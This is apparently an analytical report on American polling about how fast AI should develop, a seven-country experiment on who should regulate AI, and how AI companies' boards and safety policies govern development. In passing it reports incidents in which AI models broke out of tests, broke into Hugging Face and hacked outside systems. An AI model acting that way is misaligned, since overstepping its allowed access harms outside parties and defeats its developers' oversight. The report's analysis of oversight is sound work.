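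The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the topline for the survey of 1,330 adults described earlier, reports a design effect of 1.68. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 2.7 points, and multiplying by √1.68 gives the published 3.5. Quinnipiac's margin implies a design effect of about 1.5, so its 1,202 interviews give about the same precision as 800 from a simple random sample.

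Some pollsters leave this adjustment out. Fox News says it generally weights its results, but its margin of 3 points for 1,005 voters is what the simple formula gives. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) also weighted its sample of 2,000 adults but reported the simple formula's margin of 2.2 points. With Quinnipiac's design effect, Fox's margin would be nearly 4 points. That would not change the interpretation of a 59–33 split, but it could matter for small differences between parties or from one month to the next.

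### Answer options and survey methods

Poll results also depend on whether people can say that they don't know. In a poll of 9–11 May, YouGov (2026) found 71% saying AI was moving too fast, 27% saying the pace was about right and 2% saying it was too slow, which left nobody undecided. Three weeks later, on a similar question, YouGov (2026) found 65%, 22% and 1%, which left about 12% without an opinion. The "too fast" and "about right" shares fell by similar amounts, so the undecided probably came from both groups, and the six-point drop in "too fast" is weak evidence that concern about AI's speed fell.

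Polls can differ largely because more people are undecided in one than in another. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view, compared with 71% in the Economist's October poll. But 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, compared with 7% of the Economist's. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% in Pew's poll and 76% in the Economist's said too quickly.

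What pollsters ask seems to matter more than how they reach people. YouGov used its opt-in panel for both the CBS poll and the Economist poll, but the results were 16 points apart. The most natural explanation is that some of the 71% who thought AI was advancing too quickly did not want companies to do anything about it.

Quinnipiac seems to have used live interviewers, since its release lists some answers as volunteered. This may have raised its figure a little, because people might be reluctant to sound reckless to a stranger on the phone. But Fox also relies mainly on live interviewers, and its 59% was among the lower results.

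### Democrats and Republicans

Until the summer, Democrats were only slightly more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast. The gap was 10 points in Fox's January poll, and 9 and then 5 in YouGov's two May polls. By autumn it had widened to 22 points in AP-NORC's poll, 23 in the Economist's and 27 in CBS's.

Opinion on how fast AI should develop is now more polarized by party than it was at the time of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's early 2026 survey. In the center's account of that survey, the political scientist Matt Levendusky remarked on the "relative lack of partisan polarization" over AI, which was then a good description of opinion on AI's speed.

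Trump's rejection of a slowdown on 13 September may have widened the gap. CBS began polling three days later. Voters often follow party leaders on subjects they haven't thought much about, and Hendrix cites a Washington Post report that Democrats had made Trump's resistance to AI regulation a line of attack in the midterm elections. A Data for Progress poll on pausing AI, published on 9 September, before Trump spoke, found a gap of just 9 points. But the two pollsters asked different questions, and margins of error are wider for party subgroups than for whole samples, so the evidence for Trump's influence is only suggestive.

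The gap between Democrats and Republicans on the pace of AI seems to have widened. Between late May and early October, the share of Democrats telling YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly rose from 71% to 82%, while the share of Republicans fell from 66% to 59%. The October figures cover only registered voters, which could explain part of the change.

Most Republicans still think AI is moving too fast. Between 54% and 59% said so in the three polls that asked about its speed and published results by party. But in CBS's poll, only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. Many Republicans apparently think AI is moving too fast but don't support slowing or stopping it. Among Democrats, the share who wanted companies to slow down or stop was closer to the share who thought AI was moving too fast.

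Polls conflict on how views of AI's pace differ by age. In YouGov's late-May poll, 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. But in AP-NORC's September poll, people under 30 were more worried about speed than people over 60, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Young people have become more negative about AI in other surveys, so their view of its speed may also have changed over the summer, but two polls with different age groups can't establish that.

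### Polls on a pause or a ban

Support for much stronger measures can look higher than support for slowing down. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the bill as combining a pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

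Common Dreams did not say who paid for the poll or give the exact question. Its summary suggests that respondents had to accept or reject the pause and the ban together. Someone who wanted to ban superintelligence but let other work continue could have answered either way, so the 68% does not measure support for either policy alone.

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports an earlier poll of 1,509 adults that asked only about a pause. It found 67% in favour, 16% opposed and 17% not sure. The question described a pause, proposed by "some experts", on systems that could outperform humans at most tasks, to last until stronger regulations were in place. It did not mention that other experts disagreed. A Wall Street Journal poll reportedly found 63% in favour of a pause, but that figure adds little without the poll's wording and sample.

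Two-thirds of Americans support a pause, but only 12% told CBS that AI development should stop, and 30% told Quinnipiac that it should stop until safety could be evaluated. The main reason for the difference is probably the alternatives people were offered. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who prefers a pause to carrying on as now will say yes. When slowing down is also an option, many of the same people will choose it because they accept a pause but would rather slow down.

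The same thing happened when pollsters asked about banning data centres. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger AI regulation, surveyed likely voters in June. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) says 57% supported a ban on local data centres when it was the only proposal, but only 38% did when standards for building them were offered as an alternative. Just 6% wanted to allow data centres with no AI rules. The survey had 1,007 respondents from online panels, according to the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The 19-point drop in support is far too large to be explained by the survey's 4.2-point margin of error.

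Voters are also wary when asked about superintelligence alone. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September and defined superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Bryson Gillette had also run the 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

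In January, Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that advises Democrats, asked what would happen if AI became more intelligent than humans. Of those polled, 17% thought it would be mostly beneficial and 69% thought it would be mostly harmful.

People can oppose companies building superintelligence without supporting a law against it. A libertarian might dislike the project but not want the government to forbid it, and a patriot might want the army to build it instead. A ban on superintelligence also wouldn't take away anything people have today, unlike a limit that made the chatbot they use at work worse. The majority against superintelligence is probably real, but these questions don't measure what people would give up to prevent it.

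Organisations with a stake in the answer ran or published many of the polls on strong measures, but they don't necessarily get the results they would like. Alex Bores, who lost a race for Congress in New York after the AI industry targeted him, launched an AI safety campaign group and commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that only half said AI was moving too fast, a lower share than in any of the five polls Hendrix compared.

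### What if slowing down has a cost?

None of the five questions about speed mentioned a downside to slowing AI. The downside politicians raise most often is that the United States might fall behind China, and pollsters who mention it get mixed results.

The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). A majority preferred stricter regulation even when told that the United States might lose its lead as a result. In a Fox poll in December 2025, about eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to AI, and two in ten favoured a rapid advance to stay ahead of China.

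By contrast, a Politico poll in September found respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. Many who saw a danger of extinction evidently would not accept falling behind to reduce it, so the 63% figure does not measure support for a pause.

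The difference may be partly because Change Research asked about regulation and Politico asked about slowing down. People may hope that a country can have strict rules and still lead, just as it can regulate aircraft strictly and still build good ones. It is harder to believe that a country can slow down and stay ahead. The date may matter too, since by September Trump had made China central to the argument against a slowdown.

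More Americans consider it important to keep AI under human control than to compete with China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that large majorities of both parties in AP-NORC's poll wanted the government to prioritise human control. About eight in ten adults called that extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they could support both. Politico's question asked people to weigh one goal against the other, which is closer to what a government has to do.

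Majorities are largest when polls ask whether people would accept slower AI development for the sake of safety. In a September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% said companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. In a 2025 Gallup poll, about 80% said the government should keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.

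These are weak tests of whether people would accept a tradeoff. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so a slower pace would not be a sacrifice for them. The alternative in Gallup's question, fewer rules for safety and data security, was also unattractive. Fox's May poll has a similar weakness. Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that most voters put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, but "innovation" is too vague for people to feel they are giving up much.

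A harder test of support for a slowdown would name a benefit people want that it would delay, such as a cancer treatment arriving five years later. Support might well fall, since most Americans expect AI to help medical research. But it might hold up if people believed that medical AI could continue while general-purpose systems were delayed.

### Do people just agree with whatever sounds prudent?

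Sceptics can object that these polls reveal little about what people think, because few people want to be against safety and many will agree with any sensible-sounding statement about a subject they rarely think about. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, gives a possible example from a March Ipsos survey, in which 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow down and 76% agreed that people needed to keep up with AI's advance. Someone can believe both, but publishing only the second figure would give readers a very different impression of public opinion.

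People's tendency to agree with statements can't explain the results of the five polls Hendrix compared, because none of them asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. All five offered the current pace as an answer, and the pollsters included Fox and CBS, which are not campaigning for a slowdown. The preference for slowing AI also predates this summer's incidents. The Fox and Pew polls were taken before them, and Public Citizen's memo cites a 2023 poll in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development.

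Even polls that agree can share a bias. If most people feel that caution is the respectable answer, every pollster's results will lean toward it. Of the three polls that asked people to judge AI's speed, Fox's was the closest, with 59% saying too quickly and 33% about right. For the true split to be even, 13% of all respondents would have to have said "too quickly" while really thinking the pace was right. CBS's majority for action is much less secure. Since 44% wanted the current pace or a faster one, the majority would disappear if about 6% of respondents had chosen slowing down only because it sounded responsible.

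A better reason for doubt is AI's low salience, or how little it matters to people compared with other issues. AI came last of 13 issues in the poll for Bores's group and 29th of 39 in Blue Rose's, although Blue Rose found that it had gained more importance over the year than any other issue. People can sincerely hold an opinion on an issue they consider minor and still drop it once their party takes the other side. The widening gap between Democrats and Republicans may be an early sign of this. Polls also can't show whether people would hold the same views after hearing evidence from both sides.

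Even allowing for these objections, the polls show that most Americans think AI is moving too fast and hardly any want it to move faster. Most probably also want companies to slow down, but this is less certain, and in CBS's poll it was not true of Republicans. The polls don't support the claim that most want AI development stopped, because only a minority chose stopping in the two polls that also offered slowing down. Campaigners can accurately say that about two-thirds of Americans support a pause when the alternative is no pause. They can't yet say that most would choose a pause over strict safety rules, or would still want one if China kept developing AI.

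## Whom does the public want to decide?

If AI is to slow down, someone has to decide by how much and for how long. Pollsters have asked who should decide less often than they have asked about speed, and the answers are less clear. Few people want to leave the decision to the companies. But when people have to choose between rules written by governments and rules written by technology firms, they favor government rules only narrowly, and Americans don't agree on which public body should be in charge.

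### An experiment in seven countries

The most careful evidence comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), in which two political scientists at Swedish universities surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. The survey included a conjoint experiment, in which respondents chose between proposals whose features varied at random. Because respondents had to give up one feature to get another, their choices show how much each feature mattered to them.

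Each person considered AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, in random order. For each area they first read a short introduction that covered both benefits and risks. The one on warfare mentioned advantages on the battlefield, then concerns about human responsibility, arms races and the laws of war. They then compared three pairs of proposals for regulating AI in that area, which made nine pairs in all. Every proposal had three features:

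- **Aim:** to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen technological innovation.
- **Author:** government authorities, or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

A computer randomly set each feature of the proposals. One pair might include national safety rules written by technology firms and international innovation rules written by governments. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair, then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

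Random assignment lets researchers isolate the effect of each feature. Across more than 256,000 proposals, those aimed at safety had the same mix of authors and levels as those aimed at innovation. If people picked the safety proposals more often, the aim must have been the reason.

They did pick them more often, by about 56% to 44%, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. The other two gaps were roughly a quarter as large. Government proposals beat those by firms by 2.9 points, and international proposals beat national ones by the same amount.

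### How strong are these preferences?

The 12.5-point gap understates how often safety won when the two proposals had different aims, because in many pairs both had the same aim. If both aimed at safety, one won and one lost, whatever the respondent thought of safety. Three features with two options each make eight possible proposals, and the survey never paired a proposal with itself. For any proposal, three of the seven others had the same aim, so the aims matched in 3/7, or about 43%, of pairs.

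The published figures therefore allow a calculation of what happened in the other 57% of pairs. If *q* is the share of those pairs that safety won, then

0.5625 = (3/7 × 0.5) + (4/7 × *q*)

and *q* is about 0.61. Head to head, safety beat innovation by roughly 61 to 39. The same calculation for the other two features gives only about 53 to 47, both for governments over firms and for international over national rules.

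The result was 53 to 47, but everyone had to choose, including people with no view. It could mean that most respondents hardly cared who wrote the rules, or that two large groups cared a lot and nearly cancelled each other out. We can't tell which from an average.

Other data suggest that many of these preferences were loosely held. Respondents chose the proposal on the left 56% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen made more difference than whether governments or firms had written it. Positions were random, so this did not favour either side. About 39% of respondents also failed an attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. The preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers probably weakened the measured preferences rather than creating them.

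The preference for governments also grew during the survey. Lundgren and Tallberg report that, compared with the first area people considered, it was four points stronger in the second and three points stronger in the third. Since the overall average was 2.9 points, governments must have led by only about half a point in the first area. People may have worked out what they thought as they compared proposals, but few seem to have started with a firm view that governments should write the rules.

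Proposals by technology firms, proposals for innovation and national proposals were less popular than the alternatives, but all still received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. When the researchers asked more simply whether AI "requires regulation", the average answer was 5.3 out of 7 overall and above the midpoint in every country.

### Where firms and national rules did better

The seven-country averages hide large differences. The table shows the first option's lead over the second in percentage points. A minus sign means people favoured the second, and "n.s." (not statistically significant) means chance could explain the gap.

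| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (n.s.) |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (n.s.) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 (n.s.) | 1.6 (n.s.) | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 (n.s.) | 10.5 | −4.0 |

In Britain, safety won by about 69 to 31 in a head-to-head comparison. In China and India its lead was too small to rule out chance, so the paper's statement that people in all seven countries put safety first is a little too strong. Both leads become statistically significant without the survey weights. Those weights matter a great deal in India, where 58% of respondents had higher education and some of the few less-educated respondents counted as 17 people each.

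Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms to governments for writing the rules on AI in the workplace, but they did not favour firms for policing or warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to private bodies where the state is poorly equipped to govern complex technology. That may be right, but a preference found only for the workplace gives it limited support.

Chinese respondents had the strongest preference for government, about 59 to 41 head to head, and were the only ones to prefer national rules. Americans were indifferent between national and international rules. Any international limit on frontier AI would depend mainly on these two countries, whose publics were the only ones in the survey that did not prefer an international approach. The American result gives a president no popular mandate for an agreement with other states, but it also shows no sign of broad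 public opposition to one.

### Is policy out of step with the public?

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that there is a "systematic misalignment" between how the major powers regulate AI and what citizens want. They place the European Union closest to public preferences because its AI law emphasises safety, public authority and international cooperation. They place the United States furthest away, and describe its approach as putting innovation first, relying on companies to regulate themselves and keeping decisions national, a combination that was the least popular of the eight.

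For the United States, the claim holds up well on the aim of regulation and poorly on the rest. Americans chose safety over innovation by about 65 to 35, but governments over firms by only 52 to 48, and they had no preference between national and international rules. The aim of the rules mattered about six times as much as who wrote them. According to the paper's statistical model, Americans would choose national safety rules written by firms about 57% of the time, and international innovation rules written by governments about 43% of the time.

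The paper finds a mismatch in China partly because it compares Chinese policy with the average opinion across all seven countries. Chinese respondents preferred the level of regulation that the paper attributes to their government, and they had no clear preference between safety and innovation. Chinese policy therefore looks fairly well aligned with Chinese opinion, as far as an online survey in an authoritarian country can capture it.

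The American result suggests that people would accept self-regulation if it made AI safer, but respondents had to take each proposal's aim as given. When they read that technology firms would write rules to protect people, they had to assume the rules would do so. In real life, people may doubt that a company writing its own safety rules is aiming for safety. This doubt may be why many people object to companies, and the experiment removed it by design. The 53 to 47 result is therefore better read as a preference about who writes the rules when everyone's intentions are known.

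The proposals also concerned how employers, police forces and armies use AI, rather than how fast companies should build new models. Opinion varied even across these three areas. Governments led firms by only 0.6 points on workplace AI but by 4.6 on policing, and the preference for international rules was strongest for warfare (5.0). The experiment did not include superintelligence, where people might also prefer international rules because the dangers would cross borders. Respondents also could not choose scientists, a citizens' assembly or no regulation.

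Opinion may also have changed since December 2025, which was months before AI systems broke out of their tests. In the experiment, people who considered AI risky preferred safety more strongly, so a year of alarming incidents would, if anything, have strengthened the public's preference for it. The effect on the choice between governments and firms is harder to guess, because views of risk made less difference to that choice.

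### Whom do Americans trust?

Americans have little trust in the people who run AI companies. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% trusted the leaders of AI companies either "not so much" (29%) or not at all (45%). Another 21% had some trust in them, and only 3% had a lot.

Confidence in the government is no higher. In February, 67% of adults told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Slightly fewer, 59%, had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. These two results are not directly comparable, so they don't establish that Americans trust companies more. Pew asked whether the government would be effective but whether companies would be responsible, and a voter can consider officials well-meaning but too slow. "U.S. companies" also includes businesses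 such as a supermarket that uses AI to order stock, which people may trust more than the executives Quinnipiac asked about.

Other pollsters have found similar doubts about the government. In January, 63% of voters told Fox News they lacked faith in the government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has changed little since 2023. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that in May two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use.

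An earlier Pew report, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), found much less distrust, with 47% having little or no trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively and 44% having at least some. Because the 47% falls between the 62% of 2024 and the 67% of 2026 in time, it is more likely to reflect the question's wording than a real fall and rise in distrust, as some people may trust their country more readily than its government.

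Much of the distrust follows party lines. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives the figures behind the parties' reversal after Trump returned to office:

| Little or no confidence in... | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
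| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Democrats' distrust of the government rose by 20 points in two years, while Republicans' fell by nine. Agencies and laws changed less than these opinions did, so many people were evidently judging the administration rather than the institution. Each party's opinion of companies moved in the same direction but by less, perhaps because some technology executives had become associated with Trump. Still, 61% of Republicans doubted a government led by their own party, so party loyalty explains the change in distrust better than its overall level.

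Voters also see little difference between the parties on AI. In April, Fox News found that 51% thought Democrats would handle it better and 46% thought Republicans would, a gap within the margin of error. The wording of the question seems to have led almost everyone to pick a side. An NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in late February and early March found that they trusted neither party to handle AI adequately, according to The Washington Times (2026). Fortune reported that in an AP-NORC poll this autumn, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few people gave either party the advantage.

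### Which institution would Americans choose?

Americans' answers about who should be in charge of AI depend heavily on how pollsters divide up the options. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% chose Congress and 11% chose the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

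Fox accurately described this as little agreement on who should steer AI. In total, 61% of voters wanted some part of government to oversee AI, and 28% wanted the industry to do it. Calling the industry the public's first choice would be misleading, because Fox divided government into three options and gave only one for industry. Still, 28% is a substantial minority, and women and younger voters leaned towards the industry, even though both groups also favoured a slower pace.

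Support for the states is probably weaker than the 26% Fox found. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and a third were not sure. In the Fox poll, people who wanted the federal government to act had to pick either Congress or the president. Both are unpopular, so some people may have picked the states to avoid them. Annenberg's question didn't require a choice between Congress and the president, and even 47% of Republicans chose the federal government.

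In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine "whether and how to develop advanced AI", first for systems that match skilled human experts and then for systems that far exceed them. In both cases, respondents ranked international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations above the companies developing the technology, which came fourth.

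This is the best sign that many Americans want experts outside politics and business to decide. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, though, and its respondents considered long lists of benefits and risks, including extinction, before they answered. There is also no "international scientific organisation" with the power to stop a company from building an AI system, so people could imagine one with scientists' expertise and none of the failings of real international organisations, and compare it with companies and agencies whose failings they know.

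The ranking varied with how much people knew. The institute tested respondents on which of 16 things AI could already do. The best-informed quarter ranked the two kinds of scientific organisation first, while the 15% who scored lowest ranked technology companies first. Similarly, in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who could answer three factual questions about AI preferred governments over firms more strongly than others did. Respondents with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs also leaned almost nine points more towards governments than people with none of these advantages. But in the institute's survey, self-described experts and people who worked in technology were more open to letting companies decide. Knowledge of AI and closeness to the industry seem to have opposite effects.

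In a poll commissioned for Alex Bores's AI safety group, which offered a less technical choice, Gold reported that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI development. Few people would choose billionaires over a group that includes themselves. The result confirms that company leaders are unpopular as decision-makers, but it does not show how respondents wanted the public to decide. A voter who agreed might have had in mind an act of Congress, a referendum or the choice of whether to buy the product.

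### Distrusting government and wanting it to act

Most Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI well, but most also want it to do more. In June and July 2026, 68% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, a view held by 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. Only 8% said it had done too much. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI.

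If 68% think the government has done too little and 67% have little confidence in it, at least 35% must hold both views (68 + 67 − 100). This minimum is approximate because the figures come from separate surveys, but the real overlap is probably much larger.

People can want the government to regulate AI while doubting that it will do so effectively. Similarly, a patient may think that her country's medicines regulator is slow and underfunded, and want it improved rather than let drug companies approve their own products. Inaction can also cause the doubt, since someone who thinks the government has done too little about AI has good reason to expect ineffective regulation. A German survey from 2023 fits this explanation. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed interviews with 1,506 people and found that support for legal requirements on AI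 was strongly associated with whether people considered the European Union's proposed rules adequate. Their analysis shows which answers go together, so it can't prove that dissatisfaction with the rules causes the support.

People who distrust the government don't necessarily trust anyone else more. Across the seven countries in the Lundgren and Tallberg study, people who trusted government more also tended to trust technology companies more, with a correlation of 0.44 (1 would be a perfect match). Many people seem to trust or distrust large institutions in general. Self-regulation by companies is not an attractive alternative to government regulation for people who distrust both.

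In the same study, people who trusted their government were no more likely than others to say that AI needs regulation, but they had a stronger preference for governments over firms to write the rules. Distrust of government apparently weakens support for letting the government write the rules without reducing demand for them. That would help to explain why Americans are much more certain that they want regulation than they are about who should provide it.

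The 86% of Americans who want AI companies to meet independent safety standards may support such a legal requirement partly because they don't have to trust either the president or the companies to judge what is safe. But "independent" doesn't specify who would write the standards or check that companies meet them. Some respondents may have pictured university scientists, others a federal agency or a private testing firm. Quinnipiac's result is strong evidence that the public doesn't want companies to judge their own systems, but much weaker evidence that it wants any particular replacement.

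## Who sets the pace now, and what do company leaders propose?

Most Americans want someone other than AI companies to judge whether AI is safe, but company executives still make most of the decisions that set the pace of AI development. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that it aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki have since retreated from that goal in an OpenAI blog post. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, they now expect AI to do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by then, alongside human researchers.

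Executives have also slowed some work. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January. The leaders of both companies want outside checks on such decisions, but most of the checks they have set up so far work only while the companies consent to them.

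### Who can overrule a chief executive?

At an American company, the board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Boards seldom decide on individual training runs, so their main power over the pace of AI is to replace the person who sets it. A board has little of that power if the chief executive controls who sits on it.

| Company | Chief executive | Who chooses the board | Who inside can overrule the chief executive |
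|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | The board; the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | A trust with no financial stake (designed to elect a majority), and shareholders | The board |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet; the two founders have about half the votes | The board, if the founders agree |
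| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes | In practice, nobody |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk | Shareholders; Musk has most of the votes | In practice, nobody |

OpenAI has the clearest internal veto. When it restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general insisted that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee keep the power to halt a model's release, even if the model met OpenAI's safety thresholds. It is less clear that the committee could stop OpenAI from training a model or using it internally, which matters because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype.

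OpenAI's board also found such powers hard to use. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The dispute was not openly about the pace of AI, but a board that dismissed a chief executive for developing AI too fast could face the same revolt, especially if employees' wealth depended on the company's growth.

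Anthropic tried to solve a different problem, pressure from investors. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company but can elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic planned for the trustees to choose a majority of the board within four years. The trustees can't veto a training run themselves, so to stop one they would have to choose directors willing to overrule Amodei. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

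At Google, the people closest to the technology are a step further from the final decision. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind but reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive.

### What do the companies' safety policies do?

Large developers also have safety policies that list the dangers to test for and the safeguards a model needs. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These policies guide chief executives' decisions but don't override them. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

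Internal warnings can fail for the same reason. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Company leaders can rewrite the policies, too. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors carried on. Nine months later it did roughly what the old promise would have required, after deciding that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend) than it could then provide. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which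 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had therefore delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, by at least six weeks. The company's leaders made both decisions, and outsiders could not hold them to either.

State law has begun to change this. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, though the developers still write the policy themselves.

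### What changed when Anthropic went public?

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and that a 17% rise on the first day valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. At that price the shares sold were worth about $95 billion, or a little over 5% of the company, so the new shareholders can't outvote the existing shareholders on their own.

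The listing probably changed the pressures on Anthropic more than the balance of power inside it. A delayed model, which used to concern only Anthropic and a few large investors, can now move a share price that employees, pension funds and newspapers follow daily. Amodei made the six-week delay public on 30 November, 11 days after the listing, so investors learned early that the company would sometimes put off revenue for safety.

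Listed companies also have to disclose more. According to Basu, Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks catastrophe is. But the company is legally responsible for what it tells investors in the prospectus.

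Shareholders who object to a slowdown would have a weak case in court. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a kind of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, courts accept the directors' balance if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person could approve. The listing made it easier to bring such a case. Shareholders of a private public benefit corporation need 2% of its shares to sue over the balance, but $2 million worth is enough once the company is listed. Shareholders who think Anthropic is neglecting safety could use the same rule.

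Basu reports that Altman said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". He may have thought public shareholders would make those decisions harder, or he may have wanted to fix OpenAI's security problems before inviting investors to examine them.

### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei asked companies to take enough time to make their models safe and wanted outsiders to confirm that they had. He set out three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order.

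The first step is to embed outside evaluators in each frontier company. A team from an organisation such as METR, an AI testing non-profit, would have lasting access to the company's work, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Outsiders could then learn about decisions that can't be seen from release dates. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Amodei reported in November that the evaluators had started work. He also asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.

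Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' access better than their authority, because a bank supervisor works for a public body that can order the bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR is a private organisation that can only report what it finds.

In the next step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". They could agree on many standards by themselves, but Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, mainly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

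In the last step, democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate to the extent that this is possible and each side can verify what the other is doing. In November, Amodei described this as working with China on AI safety while keeping American export controls on advanced chips.

### Why does Amodei want to slow down now?

Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have been wasted, and compared studying the safety of that year's models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. But he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

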